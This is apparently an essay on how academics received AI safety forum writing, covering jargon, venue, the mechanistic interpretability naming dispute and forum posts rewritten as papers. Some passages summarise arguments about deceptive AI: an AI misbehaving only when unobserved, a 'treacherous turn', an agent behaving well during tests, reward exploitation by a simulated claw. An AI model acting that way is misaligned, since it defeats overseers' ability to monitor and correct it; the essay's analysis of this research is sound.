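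Readers found Russell's excerpt the most plausible and convincing, but none of the texts changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, about 22 per text, so the experiment could only have detected a large effect. The four texts also differ in author, argument and tone, so even a large effect would have been hard to attribute to any one of these. The readers' written comments suggest that they mostly wanted better support for the claims. One saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", which is partly a complaint about tone, and others attacked the habit of extending a trend line into the future.

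### What people say about academics, and what academics say

Much of the testimony comes from forum users who know some academics, and they often report several causes together. In *Publish or Perish* (2023), David Krueger, a machine learning professor then at Cambridge and now in Montreal, urged safety researchers outside universities to write their work up for machine learning venues. One person replied that they had shown LessWrong articles to people in machine learning, whose responses mixed concerns about standing, venue, kind of argument and wording. Some said they had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason for that. Others said the article had too little connection to code and mathematics for them to judge it, and they couldn't even call it wrong because they weren't sure what it meant.

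The clearest complaint about wording came from a mainstream machine learning researcher in the same thread, who wrote that research on LessWrong often seemed harder to understand than academic papers. Colleagues who didn't know the safety literature had told the researcher the same. The researcher also criticized academic writing, complaining that people often write papers to impress a reviewer.

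Another commenter disagreed, and thought it obviously false that academics don't read blogs or that blog posts are harder to read than papers. Many machine learning papers come with a blog post that is meant to be easier. Both commenters are probably right about the posts they had in mind. A research group writes the blog post about its paper for strangers, whereas someone posting on LessWrong can usually assume that the readers are regulars.

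ZY, a newcomer to LessWrong, searched the web for some of the site's terms and found nothing relevant except on LessWrong and other blogs. Other terms already existed in academic research, and the forum's new meanings could confuse people who knew the old ones. ZY had also met professors who wondered why forum researchers didn't connect their ideas with existing papers. This complaint is strongest in interpretability.

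ZY was commenting on the largest collection of first-hand experience, *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022). It drew on between 100 and 200 conversations that Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student, had mostly with other doctoral students in Germany and elsewhere in Europe. People tended to take a paper he sent them seriously, even an unreviewed preprint, but not a blog post.

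That sounds like an effect of venue, since they can't have been trusting peer review. But a paper also differs from a blog post in wording and evidence, and he didn't send anyone the same text in both forms. One of the three write-ups he recommends sending is a sequence from the Alignment Forum, so the rule had exceptions.

Alarmist talk annoyed his listeners most. They were less likely to take him seriously when he opened with human extinction, but they got interested when he opened with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to see what a neural network is doing. Many of the conversations that began with a technical problem still turned to extinction half an hour later. He advises people to "speak in the language of academics", but when a reader proposed renaming the field "AGI safety" to avoid misunderstandings, he answered that the term mattered much less than the arguments. So his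 advice is mainly about tone and the order in which to say things.

Hobbhahn also noticed that trying hard to convince people backfired, and compared the effect to a visit from Jehovah's Witnesses. When Transformer asked Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, in 2025 how academics had seen the field until recently, she likened their suspicion to what people feel about someone who is "trying to recruit you to their religion". Forum style, with its founding essays and special vocabulary, may well add to that impression. But Hobbhahn got the reaction in person, without anyone reading a post, so a group can seem like a sect for reasons other than its prose.

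One reply to the philosopher's question about LessWrong discusses two books instead of blog posts. The commenter found Bostrom's *Superintelligence* frustrating because it spends most of its length drawing distinctions and makes few falsifiable claims. Hanson's *The Age of Em* has the opposite fault, making so many firm claims that most readers dismissed it as crazy. In the commenter's view, the academic work that gets attention makes a handful of claims and gives extensive evidence for each, so critics have something specific to dispute. Oxford University Press published both books, and Bostrom and Hanson both had university posts, but the way they argued still caused trouble.

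Insiders rank the problems in much the same way. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews with AI safety experts published by the research non-profit FAR AI, includes a question about the field's mistakes. Nine people named too much reliance on long theoretical arguments, particularly those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Eight thought the field was too insular. Only two of those eight mentioned jargon and science-fiction language, such as "p(doom)", "x-risk" (existential risk) and "HPMOR" (Yudkowsky's Harry Potter serial), which they thought put off outsiders and made the community seem like a cult. Another two of the eight wanted more contact with academia. Four people, in answers about bad messaging, said some people in the field push views that are too extreme or weird.

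The interviewer counted only what people brought up themselves, so the other 15 may have disliked the jargon too without thinking it worth mentioning. Nobody from MIRI was available for an interview. The experts had all accepted that AI might be an existential risk, so they were guessing why other people stayed away.

Krueger, one of the 17, wanted stronger language. He thought the field had been too scared to say things like "AI might take over", which he considered clear and attention-grabbing. Hobbhahn's experience suggests the opposite, though Hobbhahn was speaking to doctoral students at posters and Krueger was thinking of the wider world.

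### Jargon in other sciences

*Ten Simple (Empirical) Rules for Writing Science* (2015) compared the usual advice about writing abstracts with citation counts in several disciplines. Half of the suggestions, including the common ones about brevity and clarity, were associated with significantly fewer citations. The paper counted an abstract as short if it had fewer words than was typical for its journal, which removes some of the effect of venue. Longer abstracts may be cited more because they contain more of the words that specialists search for.

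Studies of paper titles show how easily an effect of venue can be mistaken for an effect of wording. *The advantage of short paper titles* examined the 20,000 most cited papers of each year from 2007 to 2013 and found that papers with shorter titles had more citations. The evidence was weaker after adjusting for the journal. Journals that print short titles also tend to get more citations per paper, so part of the apparent benefit of a short title came from where the paper was published. *Title, abstract and keywords*, a later guide for authors, reports that other studies of title length found positive effects, negative effects or none, and that the effects were at most moderate.

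In 2021 Alejandro Martínez and Stefano Mammola looked at more than 20,000 papers about caves. Like AI safety, cave research has potential readers in several disciplines, including biology, geology and archaeology. Papers with more specialist terms in the title and abstract had fewer citations. But these papers may also be on narrower topics, which fewer people would cite however plain the wording.

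In 2020, Hillary Shulman and colleagues at Ohio State University ran an experiment in which members of the public read short texts about technologies such as self-driving cars. Some people read a version with jargon, and others read the same information without it. Those who read the jargon found the text harder to process and felt less interested in the subject. Being able to look up definitions on the screen didn't help.

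AI safety has no study with this design, but this one shows that wording alone can put readers off. The result about definitions counts against the forum custom of linking a term instead of explaining it. The findings may apply less to machine learning professors, who regularly read unfamiliar terms in their work and will look one up if they expect the paper to be worth reading.

### Readers who understood and disagreed

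Some academics knew the arguments and didn't believe them. In the interview *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*, Krueger describes a kind of story that people have told on LessWrong, in which researchers limit an AI's contact with the world to one yes-or-no question a day. The AI still infers what the world is like from tiny rounding errors in its hardware, and tricks its way out. The people telling the story don't know how clever a superintelligence would be, so they assume it is arbitrarily clever. Many researchers reject that assumption, and would do so whatever style it was written in.

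Krueger thinks LessWrong's reputation suffered from confident claims such as that AIs will be "rational agents" and that they might base decisions on what other, imagined AIs would do. Transformer quotes him as saying that these claims lead established researchers to place LessWrong's users at the peak of "mount stupid", a joke name for the stage at which beginners know very little and feel very sure. Confidence is partly a matter of tone, but confidence in these particular ideas is what put the researchers off.

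Another disagreement was about when advanced AI would arrive. *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* reports that 75% of them expected it eventually. Of those, 32% thought it would take up to 50 years, 40% thought 50 to 200 years, and 18% thought longer. (Some people gave more than one answer.) A researcher who expects superhuman AI in the 22nd century has little reason to finish an essay about controlling it, however well written. In a 2022 comment on Hobbhahn's post, Burns called these long timelines perhaps the biggest obstacle for most academics. Hobbhahn likewise thought that whether senior academics took safety seriously depended largely on whether they expected AI to transform the world soon, though he had only talked to a handful of professors.

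Career incentives mattered too. Many of the doctoral students who accepted his argument despite its style still didn't change their research, because they needed publications and knew that safety work was a risk.

Other academics read the forums, write for them and cite them. Bowman posted a position paper on AI risk on the Alignment Forum and asked for criticism before submitting it to a language-processing conference. Krueger writes on LessWrong under his own name. Field cites Steinhardt's blog series and Gates's results, and takes the survey's definition of human-level AI from someone at MIRI. These examples show that an academic who wants the content of the posts can get used to the style. They don't show how sceptics react to it, because these people were already interested in the subject.

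Academic interest also grew quickly, though the way forum users write did not change much. The number of safety papers at the main machine learning conferences rose about twentyfold between 2022 and 2026. Saphra described safety in 2025 as a "super, super hot topic" with no shortage of students. This growth is hard to explain if the prose was the main obstacle. The obvious alternative explanation is that AI improved, so people could see for themselves what they had previously had to imagine when reading the essays.

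Hobbhahn already found these conversations much easier in 2022 than three years before, and better technology was only one of the reasons he gave. AI had become good enough for people to picture the danger, but the field had also learned to explain itself in academic language, with "more rigor and less hand-waving". He could now mention the work of respected academics, and he had become a doctoral student himself.

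## What happened when forum and university researchers studied the same models?

Most of the academics who ignored forum writing were working on other subjects, so it is hard to tell how much the writing mattered. Interpretability is a better comparison because, by 2021, two groups of researchers were studying how language models work internally, often with similar tools. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, published at their own conferences. The other group were newcomers, many of them worried about AI risk, who wrote mostly on blogs and forums and called their subject mechanistic interpretability.

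*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how these groups at first overlooked each other's work and later clashed. Both authors come from NLP, and they rely on papers and tweets rather than a count of who read whom. But they also discussed the history with Chris Olah and Neel Nanda, two of the newcomers' leading figures.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe found researchers using the word in four ways. The table tries each of them on three made-up studies. (Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way from its input to its answer.)

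| Meaning | What counts | An NLP lab changes activations to see what happens | An NLP lab finds activations that correlate with grammar | A forum regular tests only a model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Finding causal mechanisms inside a network | Yes | No | No |
| Broad technical | Any description of a network's internals | Yes | Yes | No |
| Narrow cultural | Anything from the mechanistic community | No | No | Yes |
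| Broad cultural | Any research on AI interpretability | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the narrow cultural sense, whether a study is mechanistic depends on who wrote it rather than on its method. Saphra and Wiegreffe sorted authors by whether they had entered the field through the alignment community or through NLP. Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher, had already guessed on Twitter that the difference was "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network".

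### From Distill to Anthropic's own web pages

Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" for the Circuits thread, a series of posts on networks that classify images. OpenAI researchers published the series from March 2020 to April 2021 in Distill, an online machine learning journal known for its interactive diagrams. Interpretability of image networks then mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's answer, and researchers increasingly doubted that these maps could be trusted. Olah wanted a name that would distinguish his own work, which tried to trace how neurons combine into working parts, or "circuits".

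Several of the researchers then moved to Anthropic, where they began a second series, Transformer Circuits, in December 2021. Its first article compared the work to turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can read.

These publications combine features of papers and forum posts. They report experiments, include a formal list of references and are written by teams who call themselves "we". But they also come as a linked series with no page limit and many coined terms, and Anthropic can publish them without an outside reviewer's approval. Olah and his colleague Adam Jermyn have argued that a field still working out its goals needs room to explore without fixed benchmarks. A university researcher objected in 2026 that this suits famous groups best, because people read whatever Anthropic publishes, while everyone else usually has to do well on a benchmark to get noticed.

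The new series switched from images to language, and its best-known early result was the "induction head". An attention head is a part of a language model that picks out which earlier words to use. Suppose the text so far is A B A B A. An induction head looks for an earlier A, with the help of another head that keeps track of which word followed which, and the model predicts B. NLP researchers had already described what single heads do. Explaining how two of them work together was new, and according to Saphra and Wiegreffe it excited people in NLP too. (Some researchers now want to reserve "mechanistic" for explanations of the whole path from input to output. Induction heads wouldn't qualify, because the discovery doesn't explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern in the first place.)

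The circuits approach had been new in image research, but NLP researchers were already doing related work on language. They had published analyses of what networks learn about grammar since 2016 and had held a popular workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018. ACL, the main NLP conference, added a track for the subject in 2020.

Few of the newcomers published there. Until mid-2023, Saphra and Wiegreffe write, most mechanistic research appeared on blogs, on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, on Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops, and little of it reached arXiv. Some alignment researchers advised against publishing because they feared that a better understanding of AI would help people build dangerous systems faster. Many NLP researchers didn't know the discussion existed, and the newcomers may have mistaken their silence for a lack of interest.

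### Who came up with activation patching?

Activation patching is a good case for judging the quarrel that followed, because the technique is simple and the dates are known. A model given the words "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" answers "Paris", and given "The Colosseum is in the city of" it answers "Rome". Researchers then run the Eiffel Tower sentence again, but overwrite the activations at one place inside the network with those from the Colosseum run. If the model answers "Rome", that place carries information about the city and the model uses it. If it still answers "Paris", the information may be somewhere else, or in several places at once.

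This improves on an older technique called probing, in which researchers train a small program to read a fact off the activations, such as whether a word is a noun. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the model may never use it. NLP researchers became careful with probes after finding that badly designed ones could extract more from random numbers than from a trained model.

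Two NLP papers applied patching to neural networks in 2020, one by Jesse Vig and colleagues and one by Atticus Geiger and colleagues. In his popular 2022 guide to the field, Nanda credited the technique to a 2022 paper known as ROME, which used it to find and edit facts in a language model. He also classified patching as mechanistic and ROME as not, even though ROME relies on patching. When asked what made the mechanistic field different, he wrote that it "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and taste in research.

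So the NLP researchers are right about who came first, but reinvention also happens outside forums. Geiger had the idea independently and learned of Vig's paper before publishing his own, which cites it extensively. Almost every group that used the technique also gave it a new name. Geiger's group called it an "interchange intervention", the ROME paper called it "causal tracing", and a later paper called it "activation patching". A student who searched for "activation patching" would have had trouble finding the work from 2020.

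### The charge of reinvention

NLP researchers started complaining publicly in 2023, when the newcomers began to publish at conferences. Yonatan Belinkov, a co-founder of BlackboxNLP, welcomed a paper about reading and controlling a model's internal representations as important, but wrote that it "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years. Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Others said particular results were not new.

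A safety researcher made the same charge from the inside that year, in a long post on the Alignment Forum. The researcher had often heard people tell beginners to start a project instead of reading much of the literature, and thought this was a recipe for blind spots. The main example was a pair of coined terms:

- A *polysemantic* neuron responds to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars.
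- *Superposition* is the likely reason, that a network packs in more ideas than it has neurons by letting them overlap.

Machine learning researchers had studied a closely related problem since 2012 under the name "entanglement", and a 2016 paper on word meanings had used both "polysemous" and "superposition". The critic believed that the different vocabularies had cut one generation of researchers off from another, but conceded that Olah's group seemed to have known about the earlier work and had discussed it much more thoroughly by 2022.

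Forum researchers replied in the comments. One thought it was normal, and sometimes useful, for two groups to study the same thing under different names, since each brings its own perspective. The commenter added that complaints about missing citations were almost a running joke in academia, and asked whether any older paper on entanglement had made the same points with similar experiments. The critic didn't name one, and answered that the problem was the confusion and duplicated work rather than the citations themselves.

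Another commenter suspected that the inventors of causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of a network, had overlooked Geiger's research. One of the inventors replied that they knew it well and considered their own method importantly different. He or she said they had forgotten to cite it in the post and hoped to do so in the paper. A missing citation therefore doesn't prove that researchers were unaware of earlier work, although readers of the post still wouldn't have learned about it.

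Saphra and Wiegreffe, who are hardly biased in the newcomers' favour, credit them with studying how attention heads interact, making a particular effort to solve the problem of polysemantic neurons, and intervening in networks to check claims about attention more often than earlier researchers did. Above all, they credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular.

### Why NLP researchers took up the word

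Saphra and Wiegreffe ask, "Who wouldn't want to work on mechanistic interpretability?" and give their reasons: students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and "there is free pizza". The pizza refers to student societies at elite universities that discuss AI risk over meals. Charities connected with effective altruism had given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic research. Since 2021 a training programme called MATS had brought in people from outside machine learning. One professor noticed that pre-doctoral researchers were more excited about mechanistic interpretability than about any other subject.

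An NLP researcher who called the same work "interpretability" risked missing out on all this. Many began to write "mechanistic" to show they were part of the conversation, which gave the word its broadest meaning. Olah had coined it to exclude saliency methods, but by 2024 the mechanistic community was using those too, so the word no longer excluded much.

Academics adopted the term because the people who used it had money, students and momentum. This is unusual for a coined term. Academics who complain about forum jargon usually say that it keeps them out.

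### Prose, places or training?

The NLP researchers' complaints in 2023 had little to do with prose. None of the people Saphra and Wiegreffe quote objected to jokes, the first person or rambling posts. Coined terms did some harm, because anyone searching for the new names would miss older work, but university researchers, including Geiger and the team behind ROME, coined terms too.

Venue explains more. NLP researchers couldn't respond to research on a Discord server they had never heard of. But venue doesn't explain as well why the newcomers overlooked papers that were free to read online and written in ordinary academic prose. Complaints about missing citations also grew louder when the newcomers moved to conferences. If the forums had caused those omissions, they should have become rarer after the move.

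The move did not change where people had learned the subject. Popular tutorials started their history of language-model research in 2021 or 2022, so a student could finish one without hearing of the earlier NLP work. Machine learning researchers in general had also neglected language research. Saphra found that at one leading machine learning conference in 2020, over three times as many papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any of the ACL conferences. People who came to interpretability from image research or outside machine learning would probably have missed much of the NLP literature even if LessWrong had never existed.

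Authors who spent months on a conference paper left out the same references as those who wrote up a result in an afternoon. Speed may still have contributed, because someone writing that quickly won't read five years of papers first. ACL's preprint rules also discouraged the newcomers from submitting until ACL relaxed them in 2024. Nanda has conceded that the newcomers' growing interest in general machine learning conferences had not extended to the specialised NLP ones.

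### Shared papers and continuing complaints

Researchers from both sides now write together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has 29 authors from companies, non-profits and universities, including Nanda and Geiger. It appeared as a preprint in January 2025, and the final version was published that September in a journal that posts its reviews online. The paper cites Saphra and Wiegreffe on the confusion over the name "mechanistic interpretability" and uses it in a technical sense, to mean research into the mechanisms that let a network generalise beyond its training examples.

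*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), by contrast, uses "mechanistic" broadly enough to include earlier research on language and images. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes the clash as leading to a productive dialogue, but claims that academics have not widely adopted the term.

Conference papers suggest otherwise. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to answer questions about 617 papers on explaining AI systems. One question was whether a paper claimed to be mainly about mechanistic interpretability, so the results show how often authors use the label, regardless of their methods.

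| Conference | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 18% (2023) | 23% (2024) |
| ICML | 8% (2023) | 17% (2024) |
| ICLR | 20% (2024) | 30% (2025) |

In a smaller check of 2025 papers, the share was 27% at ACL, the NLP conference, but only 8% at the main computer vision conference, although the term began in image research. The researchers checked 25 of the AI model's answers by hand and agreed with 22. Small differences therefore mean little, but the rise at all three conferences is harder to dismiss.

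Arguments about earlier work have continued, recently over sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a language model's activations as a much longer list in which only a few entries are nonzero at a time. Researchers hope that each entry stands for one idea. Anthropic's results made the method very popular in 2023 and 2024, but NLP researchers had tried it on word meanings in 2017, and the mathematics goes back to the 1990s.

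In January 2025 a university group published a benchmark on which simply prompting a model steered its behaviour better than sparse autoencoders did. In March, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported disappointing results of its own on LessWrong and gave the method a lower priority. One university researcher complained afterwards that criticism had carried little weight until respected insiders joined in. With only two months between the two reports, it is difficult to know which of them changed people's minds. (A later paper argues that sparse autoencoders can beat the simple methods after all.)

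One reader likewise asked why a forum essay about the field left out nearly everyone outside the rationalist scene, when other researchers had already met the same failures. The newcomers have adopted some older ideas, though. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective. He still makes major announcements in blog posts. In December 2025 he published two posts at four in the morning about his team's turn to more practical goals, and presented them the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

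*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey that Saphra co-wrote, gives earlier researchers far more credit than the tutorials did. It traces the field back to work on neural networks in the 1980s and before. It also counts a study as mechanistic only if it looks inside the model and tests causes by intervening, which is close to the narrow technical meaning of the word. The overview of methods shows formally published work in orange and work without peer review in green, so readers can use the web publications without mistaking them for reviewed papers.

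According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), academic labs increasingly study mechanistic interpretability, but the field is still "deeply associated" with Anthropic, AI safety and effective altruism. The Stanford linguist Christopher Potts considered this a handicap in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), an essay he wrote for a meeting of academic and industry researchers that Anthropic and Goodfire, an interpretability company, had organised. He made four suggestions for winning over sceptical colleagues, none of them about writing style: develop deeper theory, study subjects that people care about, make more concrete improvements to models, and "diversify away from AI safety".

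## What changes when forum writing is recast as an academic paper?

A few authors have rewritten their own forum work as papers, and comparing the versions shows what they thought academic readers wanted. The comparisons don't isolate the change in prose, because the authors also changed the arguments and published in a different place.

### Bostrom's route through philosophy journals

Nick Bostrom had little forum writing to convert into papers. Like Yudkowsky, he was on the Extropians list in the 1990s, but he took a doctorate in philosophy, got a post at Oxford and sent his ideas to journals.

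Bostrom's 2012 article in *Minds and Machines* on what a superintelligent AI would want covers ground that SL4 members had argued over for years. He coins many terms in it, including "instrumental convergence" and the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. But he defines each term where he uses it, and he answers the objections a philosopher would raise. For example, Derek Parfit thought some basic preferences were irrational, such as not caring about any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. If Parfit was right, perhaps a perfectly rational agent couldn't have a silly goal. Bostrom replies that by "intelligence" he only means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, and that an agent could have plenty of this skill and still be irrational in Parfit's sense.

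Later authors could and did cite the academic version. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, credits Bostrom with first describing alignment as a separate agenda for preventing harm, in works from 2011 and 2014. Yudkowsky's "Creating Friendly AI" came out earlier, in 2001, but Navaie credits the version that had a publisher.

Journal publication did less to spread the vocabulary. Most of the experts in Field's survey knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence. Machine learning researchers don't usually read philosophy journals, so most of them may never have read Bostrom's more conventional prose.

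### Basketball players and wind gauges

Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to stop working once people use it as a target. On 30 December 2017, Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, posted a taxonomy on LessWrong of four ways this can happen. David Manheim commented that he should formalise his own thinking on the subject and get in touch. Less than three months later, Garrabrant announced their joint preprint in MIRI's *New paper* (2018).

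Nearly all the quick examples in the post are about height as a measure of basketball ability. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) replaces them.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example in the post | Example in the preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high score also chooses good luck | A random seven-footer probably plays worse than the best player, who is 6'3" | None, only an equation |
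| Extremal | The usual pattern fails at extreme values | The tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk | A gauge reads too low in winds it wasn't designed for |
| Causal | Raising the score doesn't raise what it measured | Somebody takes up basketball to get taller | Windmills change the wind that a model was meant to predict |
| Adversarial | Other people exploit the measure | Would-be professionals lie about their height | People breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

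The equation for the regressional type is M = G + noise, where G is the true goal and M is the measure. Suppose G and the noise are normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance. Then the best guess for G is half of M, or 5 for a candidate who scores 10. The highest scorer is still the best choice, because a higher M always means a higher expected G. Garrabrant gave this as plain advice in the post, but the preprint reduces it to one sentence that is hard to follow.

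The preprint omits the rest of his advice. His recommendations for the extremal type included "quantilization", which means choosing at random from the better options instead of taking the very best. For the adversarial type, he suggested keeping the measure secret, then offered a second idea that he immediately called a bad plan, adding "it is just all I have". He also admitted that he couldn't think of a good AI example of the causal type. The preprint has no such admissions, and it doesn't mention the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to take over.

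In exchange, the preprint has causal diagrams, a "regulator" who picks the measure, and a set of subtypes. The causal type, for instance, is split into three:

- The regulator changes something that affects both the measure and the goal. A teacher who trains general test-taking skills raises pupils' scores on two tests at once, and one score then predicts the other less well.
- The regulator changes a step between the goal and the measure.
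- The regulator changes the measure directly, like a teacher who alters grades.

These distinctions are useful, and the post didn't have them. Neither the post nor the preprint includes experiments. The preprint is ten pages long, about 50% longer than the post, and its short reference list includes two LessWrong posts, Goodhart's original paper, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Academic form doesn't guarantee polish, either. The fourth version of the preprint, from February 2019, still contains the typos "entremal" and "defferent".

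Manheim, who had pushed for a paper, later estimated that the extra material, diagrams, typesetting and proofreading took about a hundred hours. He counted 7 citations in the first year and 50 more after that, and thought the exposure was well worth the work. Some of the citations came from far outside alignment. In 2019, Oliver Braganza cited Manheim and Garrabrant in a model of how scientists choose their sample sizes. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), about the programs that score a language model's answers during training, also cites the preprint.

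The terms have already started to drift. *The Compliance Gap* (2026), about AI systems that promise to follow instructions and then don't, cites the preprint and describes regressional Goodhart as a correlation that "breaks at the optimum". In the preprint's equation, the correlation holds, but the measure overstates the goal, and by more at higher values. A broken correlation sounds more like the extremal type. Manheim and Garrabrant partly invited this reading, since they define every Goodhart effect as a "collapse" of the relationship between measure and goal. The advice they cut would have made the difference between the two types obvious.

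LessWrong users continued to criticize the categories. One found "adversarial" too broad to be very useful. In a comment on *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, Manheim first referred a critic to the paper, but agreed that the adversarial type was the least clear of the four and needed more work.

### From "will" to "could"

The second conversion took longer. Richard Ngo, a former research engineer on DeepMind's safety team, first circulated his argument as a Google Doc and later published the best comment threads in *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at a wide range of mental tasks.) The finished report, *AGI safety from first principles*, went up on the Alignment Forum in 2020 and has roughly 15,000 words in six sections. Its central idea, which Ngo called the "second species" argument, is that if AIs become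 more capable than people and don't want to obey them, humanity could end up as only the second most powerful species on Earth.

One forum reader had to ask whether the series was for newcomers or for researchers. Ngo opened the August 2022 rewrite, posted on the EA Forum as *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, by stating that it was for people who know machine learning. The paper went onto arXiv that month, and the ICLR conference published it in 2024. By May 2025 it had reached its eighth version and gained two more authors (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022).

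The biggest change is in the verbs.

| Version | The claim about AIs' goals |
|---|---|
| *AGI safety from first principles*, 2020 | The goals "will by default be misaligned with what we want" |
| EA Forum rewrite, August 2022 | AGIs "will likely" use their intelligence to pursue very undesirable goals |
| An early abstract by Ngo and colleagues | AGIs "could learn to pursue" such goals |
| Conference abstract by Ngo and colleagues, 2024 | "Hypothetical AGI systems" "could learn to act deceptively" |

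The conference abstract also calls the work a "position paper". The possible timescale for AGI got shorter, from "within the coming decades" in the early abstract to "in coming years or decades" in the 2024 one.

The change from "will" to "could" is one of substance, not style, because a sceptic could accept the weaker claim while still rejecting the one from 2020. If academics liked the paper better than the report, part of the reason may be that its claim is easier to accept.

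Ngo also changed the kind of argument. He wrote that earlier writers had mostly reasoned from abstract principles, so he would describe an imaginary training process in three phases. In the first, the AI picks up some bad goals because its rewards are imperfect. In the second, it becomes "situationally aware", or able to use knowledge about its own training, and learns to misbehave only where supervisors won't notice. In the third, it is too capable for people to supervise, and its behaviour depends on how the goals it has learned carry over to larger tasks.

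Ngo could cite experiments for the early steps of his argument. Researchers had used human feedback to train a simulated claw to grab a ball, and it learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping it. Others had found a neuron in a game-playing network that became active when the agent's flag was taken. Ngo describes the known cases of misbehaviour as toy examples. They are good evidence that AIs exploit badly designed rewards but weak evidence about a takeover. The last phase therefore still rests on reasoning, much as it did in 2020, and Ngo cites Bostrom's 2012 article for it. The training scenario and the term "situational awareness" come from Ajeya Cotra, whose earlier essay had ranked near the bottom in Gates and Burns's pilot study.

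In December 2022 Krueger recommended *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* on Twitter as a well-written summary, and seemed pleased that it was only ten pages. Andy Matuschak, a researcher on tools for learning, turned it into study questions and answers in *Ngo et al. The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective (2023)*. Two students, Yin and Berklich (2024), presented it on a university course in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, introducing its three authors by their degrees and employers. The 2020 report also had admirers, including the philosopher Will MacAskill, who commented on the draft, and LessWrong users considered it in their annual review. These examples don't show how many sceptical academics finished either work.

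### A mesa-optimizer by another name

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" in a paper that they also posted as a sequence on the Alignment Forum. Training is a search for a network that scores well. They argued that the network it finds may sometimes search too, comparing possible actions by how well they serve an internal objective. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". If its objective differs from the one it was trained on, it is inner misaligned.

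Three years later Lauro Langosco and colleagues published a conference paper on "goal misgeneralization", in which an AI keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Their best-known example uses a video game called CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent often ran skilfully past the monsters to the end and ignored the coin.

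The two terms overlap, and people sometimes use the second as a more polite name for the first. Three hypothetical CoinRun agents illustrate how the terms differ.

| Agent | Inner-misaligned mesa-optimizer? | Goal misgeneralization? |
|---|---|---|
| Runs right out of habit, without planning | No | Yes |
| Plans a route to the end wall and doesn't care about coins | Yes | Yes |
| Wants something else, and collects coins while researchers are testing it | Yes | Not that anyone can see yet |

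"Goal misgeneralization" leaves out what happens inside the network. This helps experimenters, because moving a coin is much easier than proving that a network contains a search process. But it also obscures the third agent, the one that worried many people on the forums most. That agent behaves well on purpose during tests, so it produces no failure to measure.

Ngo used the newer term and restored some of the lost meaning in the text. In *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* he separates AIs that follow rules of thumb from AIs that pursue goals, and he defines a goal as an outcome that the network represents internally and values highly. By that definition the first agent in the table has no goal to misgeneralize. He kept a separate forum term, "deceptive alignment", for the third. The paper conveys most of what "mesa-optimizer" meant, but it needs a few more paragraphs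 to do so, and a reader who knows only the CoinRun experiment won't get that meaning from the newer term alone.

### Is the rewriting worth a month?

People on LessWrong have argued about turning forum writing into academic papers since at least 2011. That year Luke Muehlhauser, who later became the Singularity Institute's executive director in the same year, wrote a guide to how the institute could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals. He largely advised writing like the researchers already published there, using their terms and citing their literature.

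Krueger made the same case twelve years later, less patiently. *Publish or Perish* mostly condenses his conversations with safety researchers outside universities. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. When he pointed out that strangers might have useful expertise, they said they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and then that nobody had the time. He concluded that funders should pay only for work that outsiders can read and assess. He also offered the cynical thought that not publishing protects a researcher's position, because newcomers have to come and ask, and nobody more skilled turns up to make the work obsolete.

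Commenters thought the moat was weak, since anyone can follow a link to the Alignment Forum. One offered the simpler explanation that academic formatting is boring, so people exaggerate its drawbacks. Another objected to the funding idea, arguing that thousands of researchers already have to produce papers to get paid and a dozen more would add little. Someone replied that those thousands aren't being paid to work on the right things.

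Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues about how to make AGI safe, argued against turning forum posts into papers. He divided a researcher's time between working things out, explaining them to people who already worry about AI, and explaining them to machine learning researchers. For some projects, he thought, getting results into a conference would cut the time spent on the first two by half or more, especially if it affected what people chose to work on. He compared this to climate modelling, where he thought researchers should spend most of their time on their models, in their own jargon, and leave popular books to colleagues who enjoy writing them. He also argued that anyone who can write a paper without forum jargon can write a blog post without it in far less time.

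He writes some posts especially for neuroscientists and sends them cold emails about their work. Occasionally an author has told him he may be the first person besides their collaborators and referees to read their paper closely.

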